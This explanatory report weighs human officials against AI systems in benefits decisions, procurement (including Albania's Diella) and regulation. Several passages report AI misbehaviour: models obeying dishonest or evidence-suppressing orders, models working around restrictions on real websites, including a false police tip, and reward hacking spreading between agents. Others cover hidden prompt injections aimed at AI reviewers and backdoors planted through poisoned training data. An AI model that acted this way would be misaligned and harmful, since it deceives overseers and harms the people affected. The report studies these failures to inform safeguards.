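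Green also argues that requiring human review makes bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, so it has to be good enough to do that. Review also gives leaders someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man on a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. They were partly at fault, but they hadn't bought the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

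People can sometimes oversee software effectively. The hotline workers in Allegheny County mostly resisted their model's faulty scores, as Green acknowledges. The problem also isn't specific to software. Supervisors sometimes approve junior colleagues' drafts with little scrutiny, and nobody treats their signature as proof that the draft was right.

### What the experiments found

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, to test for automation bias, the tendency to defer to computers in particular. Participants made decisions about teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that clashed with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, the algorithm group did not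 follow the prediction more often than the expert group.

The second experiment found a different problem, selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and whether the adviser was human made no significant difference. A reviewer with this bias corrects some of the system's errors for one group but leaves them in place for another.

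The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to the algorithm, and it also found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, that alertness may fade. The officials may also have behaved better in the survey than they would at work.

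Newer studies find that people both follow wrong advice and reject correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed wrong algorithmic advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often rejected correct advice. The cadets were better at resisting wrong advice but not similarly willing to accept correct advice, so teaching officials to be suspicious may simply replace one error with the other.

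Advice from a language model can mislead even trained professionals. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six cases to diagnose with recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group without planted errors. The trial was small and limited to medicine, but caseworkers with less expertise and more cases to get through are unlikely to do better.

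Reliance on an AI system can also build up over time. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which people relied more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them think a problem through. When the system later went wrong, people missed even obvious errors. A short pilot with keen staff and a new tool would not reveal this.

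The more accurate an AI system is, the harder it is for a reviewer to catch its errors, because people are bad at spotting rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Reading files is a different task, but a reviewer who has just approved 99 correct drafts is probably also more likely to miss an error in the next one.

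### Two hundred files a day

Suppose an official must review 200 AI-drafted disability decisions in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. That leaves two minutes and 15 seconds for each, however long the medical file. Suppose also that 95% of the drafts are correct, so ten are wrong. Assume that at this speed the official catches 30% of the wrong drafts and mistakenly overturns 2% of the 190 correct ones.

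The official could instead spend 22 and a half minutes on each of 20 files and let the others through unreviewed. Suppose that with this much time the official catches 80% of the errors in those files and overturns only 1% of the correct drafts. The result then depends on how the files are chosen, because a random 20 would contain one wrong draft on average, while a well-chosen 20 might contain six.

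| Arrangement | Errors caught | Correct drafts spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All 200 files, quickly | 3 | 3.8 | 10.8 |
| 20 random files, carefully | 0.8 | 0.2 | 9.4 |
| 20 well-chosen files, carefully | 4.8 | 0.1 | 5.3 |

The numbers are invented, but the same rule applies generally. If all mistakes are equally bad, review helps only when more than half of the overrides are correct. The hurried official makes 6.8 overrides a day, of which three are correct, so the agency is paying for review that makes its decisions slightly worse. If a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful award, overrides that turn refusals into awards could be worthwhile even if fewer than half are correct.

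The best arrangement in the table is harder to defend under Article 22 than quick review of all 200 files, because 180 people receive a decision that no human has looked at. With quick review, the agency can argue that a human decided each case. A rule about "solely" automated decisions can therefore lead an agency to have its reviewers check too many files too quickly, unless courts ask how long reviewers had for each one.

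Choosing the 20 files is also difficult. If the system is confidently wrong about a whole type of claim, reviewing only its low-confidence cases is likely to miss those errors. An agency could review a mix of low-confidence cases, claims from people who object, and a random sample. Only the random sample is likely to find errors that the system hasn't flagged and the claimant hasn't noticed.

### Making review work

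Time helps reviewers only if they have something to check the draft against. The hotline workers had their own sources of information, but an examiner who sees only an AI-written summary can't notice that it leaves out a hospital letter. Green cites evidence that people do better if they record a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's, though this takes longer. Spatola reports from a Stanford analysis that explanations help mainly when checking them is easier than doing the task from scratch. A draft that links each claim to a page of the medical file would be easier to check than three fluent paragraphs of reasons.

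Agencies often judge human review by the override rate, the share of recommendations that officials change, but this is a weak measure. European and British guidance, as Green describes it, warns that if people agree with a system too often, its decisions may count as solely automated. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found that job-centre clerks changed only 0.58% of the categories that a program assigned to unemployed people, which looks like rubber-stamping. Swedish caseworkers overrode their model far more often, but on average their overrides made matters worse. A perfect reviewer of the system in the worked example would override only 5% of its drafts, so an agency that required 10% would force reviewers to change correct drafts.

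The Polish clerks' reasons for agreeing reportedly included lack of time and fear of trouble with their supervisors. Many offices create that fear unintentionally. If an override needs a written justification and a supervisor's approval, while agreement needs one click, a busy official will agree. Accountability can help, since people who expect to answer for a decision examine it more thoroughly and use more information, according to *Computer Says No* (2021). But officials need to answer for wrongly agreeing as well as wrongly overriding, because one who faces questions only after a bad override learns to stop overriding. An agency could also ask for reasons in a random sample of agreements.

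Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. Sending them the results of appeals would help, though appeals take months and many people never file one. Airport screeners get faster feedback. Software inserts images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags, and screeners learn at once whether they missed one. A benefits agency could plant drafts with known errors in the queue and remove them before any letter went out. The agency could then measure how many errors reviewers catch, and reviewers would encounter errors more often.

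Human review needs staff and continuous attention, which agencies may not have. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six German officials from six agencies and found that oversight teams got involved when something changed, such as a new project or a new kind of data, but generally not after a system was approved. Staff outside the digital units often had heavy workloads and saw supervising imperfect tools as a burden.

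### Institutional oversight

Green would require an agency to publish a report before it uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, justifying the algorithm and giving evidence that the planned human review works. Researchers would test people and the algorithm together in a laboratory, first with laypeople and then with the officials who will use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Once the algorithm was in use, the agency would keep monitoring how officials and the algorithm work together.

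Green would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy algorithm could make most low-discretion decisions with little or no human involvement. In all other cases, humans would remain the main or only decision-makers. An untrustworthy algorithm could not be used at all for decisions that need much discretion, and in the remaining cases an algorithm could assist only if research showed a benefit.

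This would probably have caught Robodebt. The government would have had to explain in a public report how the program calculated debts, and anyone who had worked irregular hours could have seen the flaw in averaging income. It also makes the leaders who chose a system accountable for it. But elected councillors are busy too, and can approve a long technical report with as little scrutiny as a caseworker gives a draft. Green also puts the burden of proof on the algorithm, while the human process stays in place by default. Human processes ought to face the same test, because otherwise an office whose judges differ as widely as Social Security's once did would never have to file a report.

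### Is there a right to a human decision?

The legal scholar Aziz Huq's 2020 article, *A Right to a Human Decision*, questions the idea behind Article 22. It considers whether such a right would make decisions more accurate, give people a better chance to take part and hear reasons, treat people more as individuals, or prevent wider social harms. It concludes that none of these justifies a general right. Machines are sometimes more accurate, and human officials often give inadequate reasons or none. The article instead proposes an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that meets standards on matters such as due process, privacy and discrimination.

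Defenders of human decisions have replies that don't depend on accuracy. Reuben Binns argues that individual justice means judging each case on its own merits, and that a system that generalises from past cases cannot do this when a case has a feature nobody anticipated. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy the person who judges should be someone who could also be judged. Unlike software, a judge can imagine being a defendant and may one day become one.

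Those arguments are strongest for criminal sentences and child custody, and weak for speeding fines. They also require a human who actually judges the case. An official with two minutes per file cannot consider each case on its merits or imagine being the claimant, so if that official's signature is enough to satisfy the right to human review, the right protects neither value. Huq's alternative also has a weakness, because a person with one refusal letter cannot tell whether the system that produced it meets the standard. Somebody with access to thousands of decisions has to check and publish the result.

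A right to reach a human after an automated refusal is easier to justify, because it directs officials' time to people who say something went wrong. Green objects to relying on this right because many people lack the knowledge or means to use it, and those who do use it may wait a long time while the harm continues. An agency could reduce that problem by automatically sending some refusals to a human, starting with those that would leave a person without income, and by continuing payments until the review ends. The reviewer would need the original records, enough time to read them and the power to reverse the decision.

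## Which is easier to corrupt?

Someone can make a decision-maker break its duty in a particular case by bribing it, deceiving it with false evidence or, if they have authority over it, ordering it to do wrong. An official with the power to reverse a refusal can take a bribe to do so. Because a program has no use for money, at least one government has presented an AI system as a cure for corruption, but this addresses only bribery. The evidence on bribery is the strongest of the three because economists have run large field trials on it.

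### Bribes and missing money

Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) measured theft from road projects in 608 Indonesian villages. Local officials bought the materials and hired the workers. Engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, and Olken compared the likely cost with the villages' accounts. In villages with the usual 4% chance of a government audit, about 28% of the recorded spending was missing. Telling officials in advance that auditors would definitely come cut this by about eight percentage points. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money made little difference on average.

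Officials respond to the risk of getting caught, but most of the theft continued even though everyone knew an audit was coming. Auditors mostly found faults in the paperwork, which is weak evidence for a prosecution. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the project jobs to their relatives, which doesn't show up as missing money.

Two trials in India removed some officials from the payment chain. Both involved a programme that guarantees paid work to rural households, where dishonest officials can claim wages for people who never worked. In Bihar, Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2020), in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, tested a reform that let village councils bypass two higher tiers of officials. Instead of asking those officials for funds, the councils entered workers' names and wages in a database, and the state paid the councils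 directly. Recorded spending fell by about a quarter, but according to household surveys, people worked and earned as much as before. The payroll also listed fewer nonexistent households.

*Building State Capacity* (Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, 2016) studied smartcards in 157 subdistricts of Andhra Pradesh with about 19 million people. Workers proved who they were with a fingerprint and collected their wages from a bank's agent in the village. The share of wages that went missing fell from about 31% to about 18%, although the state had moved only around half of payments to the new system.

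The technology in these trials was much simpler than most AI systems. It followed fixed rules and didn't decide who deserved work, but it made inventing workers or taking a cut of the money harder. Such technology doesn't always help. When the state of Jharkhand introduced fingerprint checks for food rations, the same three economists found no measurable fall in theft at first, and households that hadn't linked an identity number to their ration card lost about a tenth of their benefits.

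People can also corrupt a decision made by software by falsifying the data it uses. Colombian households qualified for social programmes if their poverty score was below a cut-off. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that after local officials received the scoring formula, a suspicious number of households began to score just under the cut-off. Changing a few answers on the form was enough to make a household eligible. Disclosing a formula helps honest claimants contest a decision, as income averaging in Robodebt showed, but it also lets dishonest officials work out which answers to change.

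Automation can make a bribe worth more by concentrating decisions in one system. Suppose an agency awards €100 million of contracts a year, split evenly among 20 procurement officers, and a corrupt supplier makes an extra 10% on any contract it wins dishonestly. Corrupting one officer is worth up to €500,000 a year to that supplier. If a single AI system scores every bid, corrupting the person who sets its scoring weights is worth up to €10 million a year. The automated system may still be safer, because the agency has one person to watch instead of 20 and can require a second signature and a permanent record for every change. But the agency has to protect that post far better than it protected an ordinary officer's.

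### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, announced that an AI system called Diella would be the minister for public procurement. Diella was to assess each bid independently and help make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Rama later gave a reason for wanting a non-human: "We are a country of cousins", as translated in Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*. An official may be related to a bidder, a conflict of interest that a program doesn't have.

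Diella's work has been more modest. It started in January 2025 as a chatbot, and a year later Koha described it as helping people apply for government services online. That may reduce petty corruption, since people can avoid visiting an official who wants a bribe. But when Rama presented a new procurement system in November 2026, Diella was still "being prepared" to help with tenders, and the government promised that humans would still make the decisions, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a release from the government's Media and Information Agency. A second virtual assistant, Gjoni, is due to join it, as 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reported. Koha also mentions a German Council on Foreign Relations analysis from December 2025 that credited the AI ministry with making tender decisions more efficient and impartial, which is hard to reconcile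 with Diella still being prepared to help with tenders 11 months later.

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which built Diella and runs much of the Albanian state's digital infrastructure, is under investigation for corruption. In December 2025 SPAK, the country's special anti-corruption prosecution office, announced the house arrest of AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that SPAK has investigated 19 of the agency's procurement procedures, worth up to about €59 million in total. Prosecutors allege that senior officials let a criminal group pick the winners in advance and inflate the value of tenders. They accuse two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, of being central figures in the group.

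Prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025 to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which relays an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Prosecutors also allege that officials took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders.

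These are allegations, and the investigation was still open in mid-November 2026. In August, IntelliNews reported that prosecutors had charged the agency's two former heads and two technology company owners but had not indicted any of them. French authorities arrested Beqiraj in July after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power plant, and Albanian police arrested Agasi a month later. A court approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, but an appeals court overturned part of what the prosecutors had asked for. Rama has defended Karçanaj and called her arrest rushed, according to Balkanweb. By early November, the High Court had replaced her house arrest with a duty to report twice a month, and she also faced a travel ban, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. She reported again on 17 November,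 according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026). The case now also involves a former head of the state intelligence service, who faces charges of taking bribes and laundering money, according to Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026), which relies partly on unnamed sources.

If the allegations are true, a program that scored bids fairly would have made little difference. When threats drive rivals away, the program can only score the bids that remain. When an official inflates the price ceiling or writes the technical requirements to fit one firm, the program will correctly rate that firm the best fit. Rama wants Diella to oversee those earlier steps as well, which would close some of these gaps but would also give anyone who could tamper with Diella influence over the whole tender.

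Someone could rig a tender without altering the bids. A developer could leave out a warning sign, such as two bidders with the same address. An administrator could change the relative weight of price and experience a week before a large tender. Rama says Diella will also assemble each company's file from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to collect certificates. Forging a certificate would then be pointless, but a clerk who secretly deleted a tax debt from a register could help a firm in every tender at once. A supplier's lasting influence over the system's design would be even harder to detect.

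The government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but as of an August report by IntelliNews, it had not fully explained how the system would oversee tenders. An agency independent of AKSHI would have to audit the registers, the settings and the people with access. So far, the most visible check on AKSHI has been a human institution, a prosecution office independent enough to pursue the agency's leaders.

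Ordinary procurement rules may also have done more than Diella. Rama's own figures show that the share of procurement procedures negotiated directly, without prior notice, fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% in the latest year. Nothing suggests that Diella contributed to that fall. The figure also does not capture tenders that looked competitive but had a prearranged winner, which is what prosecutors allege happened at AKSHI.

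### Forged papers and misleading inputs

Bribery requires a willing insider, but deception works even on honest decision-makers, and people are easier to deceive than you would expect from their job titles. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), David White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and experienced officers did no better than new ones.

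Institutions can also leave gaps that no individual official is responsible for closing. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office applied online or by phone for subsidised health insurance for 12 invented people, and the federal marketplace approved 11. When the marketplace asked for proof, investigators sent fictitious documents, but the contractor that processed them had no duty to look for fraud beyond obvious alterations. Software and staff were both involved, and each part of the process could be run on the assumption that another had done the checking.

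A false payslip can fool an AI system too. A language model can also mistake text in a document it is assessing for instructions, because it receives both as text. In July 2025 Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper, found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable assessment. A human reviewer would miss instructions in white type, or would recognise them as cheating if they noticed them. Predictive models have a related problem, because small changes to an input that a human reader would consider unimportant can push a score across a threshold.

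Fraudsters can also practice on software. Someone who shows a forged letter to a benefits officer gets one try and risks arrest. If the office uses a commercial language model, a fraudster can buy access to the same model and privately test hundreds of versions of the letter. A version that works may then work in every office that uses the system. But software can also compare a new document with every earlier one and detect that 40 claimants have submitted the same bank statement. An agency can also fix a known weakness in the software everywhere at once, while years of experience had not made the passport officers better at spotting impostors.

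The best protection for both is to rely less on the document. An agency that gets earnings data directly from employers or the tax office doesn't need anyone to judge whether a payslip looks real. If a language-model agent has to read applicants' documents, the agency can limit what the agent is able to do. For example, the agent might only extract dates and amounts, while a program with fixed rules calculates the benefit and the agent has no power to issue a payment. A hidden instruction could still corrupt an extracted figure but couldn't order a payment. Similar limits protect human officials, which is why many offices don't let the person who approves an invoice also pay it.

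Any comparison should include tests of both officials and AI systems. An agency could send the same forged applications to its officials and its AI system, then have a specialist team adapt the forgeries to each. Testing the system only with forgeries designed to fool people would miss weaknesses specific to software.

### When the boss gives the order

A superior can corrupt a decision by ordering the wrong result, even if the evidence is honest and the decision-maker can't be bribed. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) compared how people and language models respond to such orders. Its 13 experiments had more than 8,000 participants, and many used a game in which someone sees a die roll in private and earns more money for reporting a higher number.

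In one version, participants wrote instructions for an agent that would report the rolls for them. Separate groups of people, and the language model GPT-4, then carried out the instructions. The human agents earned a bonus for complying. Nearly all the agents, human and machine, followed honest instructions. When the instructions asked for complete dishonesty, 42% of the human agents complied, while GPT-4 complied 93% of the time, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

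The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. Human agents followed 26% of the fully dishonest instructions and GPT-4 followed 61%, both lower than in the die game. The researchers suggest that the models complied less often because the rule against tax evasion is better known.

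The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. In the die game, Llama followed 79% of the fully dishonest instructions and the other models 98%. A reminder about fairness and integrity helped a little. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. But an agency can't write a separate ban for every kind of wrongdoing, and a corrupt manager who controls the instructions could delete the bans.

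The study also tested the people who give the orders. When participants reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. About 75% stayed honest when they had to spell out the rules for a machine to follow, but only about 15% did when they just had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The dial let them get a dishonest result without asking for one. A minister who tells a language-model agent to "reduce overpayments by A$1.7 billion" is similarly setting a goal without saying how to reach it, and can later say that nobody asked for false debts.

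The four models are now old, and newer ones vary. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, January 2026) tested 16 models with a much more serious order. Each model monitored messages at a fictional company, with instructions to protect profits and obey the chief executive. The messages implied that the chief executive had attacked an employee who had found evidence of fraud, and had left him or her bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then asked the model to delete the employee's messages. Each model faced the scenario ten times, and the models suppressed evidence in 105 of the 160 runs.

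| Developer | Earlier model, runs that suppressed evidence | Later model, runs that suppressed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 10 of 10 | GPT-5.2: 0 of 10 |
| xAI | Grok 3: 10 of 10 | Grok 4: 5 of 10 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 10 of 10 | Gemini 3 Pro: 9 of 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0 of 10 | Claude Sonnet 4: 0 of 10 |

GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. OpenAI's o3 also refused in every run, but models from Mistral and Z.ai, among others, always obeyed. An agency therefore can't assume a recent model will refuse. Rivasseau tested one scenario with one wording and had no human comparison group, and some models may have detected that it was a test. Developers have since released stronger models.

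Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to hide an assault in all ten runs, yet it followed nearly every request to lie about a die roll. Most official corruption looks more like lying about the die roll, since it involves a changed date or a slightly generous score, with no visible victim. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) similarly found that models were more willing to help with offences against public order and the public interest than with those against a particular person or someone's property.

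### How officials respond to unlawful orders

Köbis's human agents were strangers online with only a small bonus at stake. Officials have bosses and careers, and people have been less willing to refuse in experiments with authority figures. In Stanley Milgram's best-known study, published in 1963, 26 of 40 participants obeyed an experimenter until they believed they were giving someone a 450-volt shock. In a 1966 study by Charles Hofling and colleagues, an unfamiliar doctor phoned 22 nurses and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose of a drug, and 21 of them set out to do it.

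People find it easier to refuse an order when others refuse with them or when they can consult colleagues. In another of Milgram's experiments, two actors posing as fellow participants refused to go on, and only four of the 40 real participants continued to the end. When Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a version of the nurse study in 1977, with a drug the nurses knew and colleagues they could consult, 16 of 18 did not carry out the order. In an office full of copies of one AI system, no copy has an independent colleague to consult or join in refusing.

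The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has both resisted political pressure and yielded to it. In September 1972 John Dean, counsel to President Nixon, gave the head of the IRS, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in a safe. But since 1969 a special IRS unit had been collecting files on activists, and it eventually held more than 11,000. Human officials are an unreliable safeguard, though a large unlawful operation needs many of them, and any one may refuse or talk to a journalist.

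### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) worry that automation would remove this safeguard. They use the term "AI henchmen" for loyal agents that will break the law for whoever directs them. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine such agents at the IRS choosing the president's opponents for audits, without leaving any record of a decision to do so. A human auditor given Dean's list could fear prosecution, but an AI agent would not, and the officials who deploy it may be immune from lawsuits.

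O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose designing AI agents that serve their principals but refuse to break a core set of laws, including criminal and constitutional law. The law would impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them the rights of a person. Congress could refuse to fund a US federal agency's AI agent until the agency had shown, by a specified test, that the agent obeys the law even when instructed to break it. They think this matters most for coercive powers such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment, and probably not at all for an agent that designs leaflets for national parks.

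The idea has a basis in existing law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that under the law of agency, agents have always kept their own duty to obey the law, so that a principal can't escape responsibility by getting someone else to do the harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent that accepts the law as a standard for its actions from one that obeys only to avoid penalties. Since penalties don't deter software, an AI system would need to accept the law in something like the first sense.

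A requirement that AI agents obey the law is easiest to apply to clear crimes. Robodebt's unlawfulness is obvious now, but in 2015 the evidence for it was a warning from one department's lawyers, which officials elsewhere disregarded. An agent that trusted its own department's legal advice might have gone ahead with income averaging. An agent that stopped whenever a lawyer had doubts might leave thousands of people without their benefits. An agent that settled the question itself would be doing the courts' job, and the company that trained it would influence the answer. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open how such agents should handle legal uncertainty, and whether the requirement would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

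A more modest version might work better in a benefits office. The agent would refuse flagrantly illegal orders. In doubtful cases, it would continue existing payments, hold back new penalties and send the question to someone outside the department's chain of command. It would also keep a copy of the order where the person who gave it couldn't delete it. Such a record would have been useful in Robodebt, where investigators struggled to establish what officials knew.

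Testing agents is also difficult. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone could be sure that an agent obeys the law when nobody is watching, or that it has no backdoor, a secret phrase that switches its limits off. A government that wanted henchmen could submit one version for testing and run another, so an outside body would have to check that the version in use is the one that passed.

### Misconduct that nobody ordered

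An AI system can breach its duty even when nobody has tried to corrupt it. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

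In one of the incidents, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, *Fortune* reported in October 2026. The site marked the tip as spam. Nobody detected and reported the incident for two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Officials bend rules to get a job done too, but an official who invented a murder tip would normally have a motive that investigators could look for.

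An agency that buys a model depends partly on the developer's assurances about this kind of behaviour. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed one such assurance, Anthropic's claim that as of July its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims that people didn't intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. It described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Even if the claim is sound, it covers only catastrophic harm, so a procurement office could learn little from it about everyday misconduct such as wrongly awarding a contract. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, the assurance also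 gets weaker with each more capable model.

Misconduct can spread between AI agents too. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) covers 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by cheating instead of doing it. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat hardly reduced the cheating, and agents went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those next to a cheater cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

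People corrupt one another as well. In a 2015 experiment by Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi, pairs of people rolled dice and earned money only if they reported the same number. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but the pairs reported a match in more than 80% of rolls. Staff turnover, professional rules and the occasional colleague who refuses to take part give human offices some protection. Vaid's results are a particular problem for an agency that wants one AI agent to draft decisions and a second to review them. Before relying on the reviewer, the agency should plant some cheating in the drafts and see whether the reviewer reports it or copies it.

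## Who can capture the decision-maker?

Anyone who wants favourable decisions year after year can shape an agency's goals or the information it relies on, which is easier than bribing or deceiving officials one case at a time. Companies have done this to regulators, and rulers have done it to courts and tax offices. AI systems give companies and rulers new ways to do it.

### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

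In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. According to Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, the article undermined the idea that regulation exists only to correct market failures for the public. Suppose a rule costs ten million households €2 a year each and gives five firms €4 million each. No household will spend a day fighting over €2, while each firm will pay for a lobbyist. Stigler took this point about small, organised groups from the economist Mancur Olson, as ProMarket (2021) explains.

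Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, which railways wanted to keep low. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so lost less business to trucks.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that later scholars concluded too readily that regulators had been captured. These scholars often cite an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new railway commission because, he said, such bodies come to share the industry's view as they age. This was a prediction, so the letter is not evidence of what the commission did.

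Carpenter and Moss set a three-part test. Anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry's deliberate actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift. This requires judging what the agency would otherwise have done, which Engstrom (2013) calls a difficult counterfactual. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests identifying the public interest from what the legislature wrote into law.

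Under this test, capture can also be weak or strong. It is weak if the public still gains from the regulation, but less than it should, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a new agency. Carpenter and Moss think weak capture is fairly common, so evidence of industry influence is usually a reason to repair an agency rather than abolish it.

### How interests capture a human agency

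Future jobs are the best-measured channel of capture. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) studied US patent examiners. Each examiner handles applications from many firms, so the researchers could compare an examiner's treatment of a future employer with the same examiner's treatment of other firms. Examiners granted over a tenth more patents to the firms that later hired them, and much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. A preference among firms for hiring examiners who understood their inventions wouldn't explain the leniency toward firms that never hired them. Later inventors also cited the resulting patents less, which suggests lower quality.

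In a 2015 study, Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On the whole, the evidence suggested that lawyers who hoped for private-sector jobs enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill. But there was some sign of leniency among those who went on to defence firms in Washington.

Agencies also depend on industry for information. When the US aviation regulator assessed pilot training for the Boeing 737 MAX, two Boeing pilots misled it about a new flight-control system, and the regulator left the system out of a key report. Boeing admitted this in a 2021 settlement, after two crashes had killed 346 people. Influence through a shared outlook is harder to prove. The legal scholar James Kwak calls it "cultural capture" when regulators adopt the views of people they admire or mix with socially, without expecting a reward.

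A government can influence an agency through political appointments. Asylum denials rose after the US government replaced many immigration judges, which shows how quickly this can work. The rise alone doesn't show whether the government captured the courts or corrected them, because that depends on how many of the refused claims met the legal standard.

### The same channels in an AI system

| Channel | Human agency | AI system |
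|---|---|---|
| Future jobs | Officials favour possible employers | The system wants no job, but the staff who buy and configure it may |
| Information | Industry supplies data and expertise | The supplier picks the training data and often runs the tests |
| Outlook | Officials absorb the industry's assumptions | Training instils assumptions in every copy of the model |
| Control from above | Ministers appoint and dismiss | Whoever controls instructions and updates can change all later decisions |

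Tampering with training data may take little effort. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could give a language model a hidden trigger, and that this number worked on both the smallest model they tested and one more than 20 times larger. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than making them favour one company's bids.

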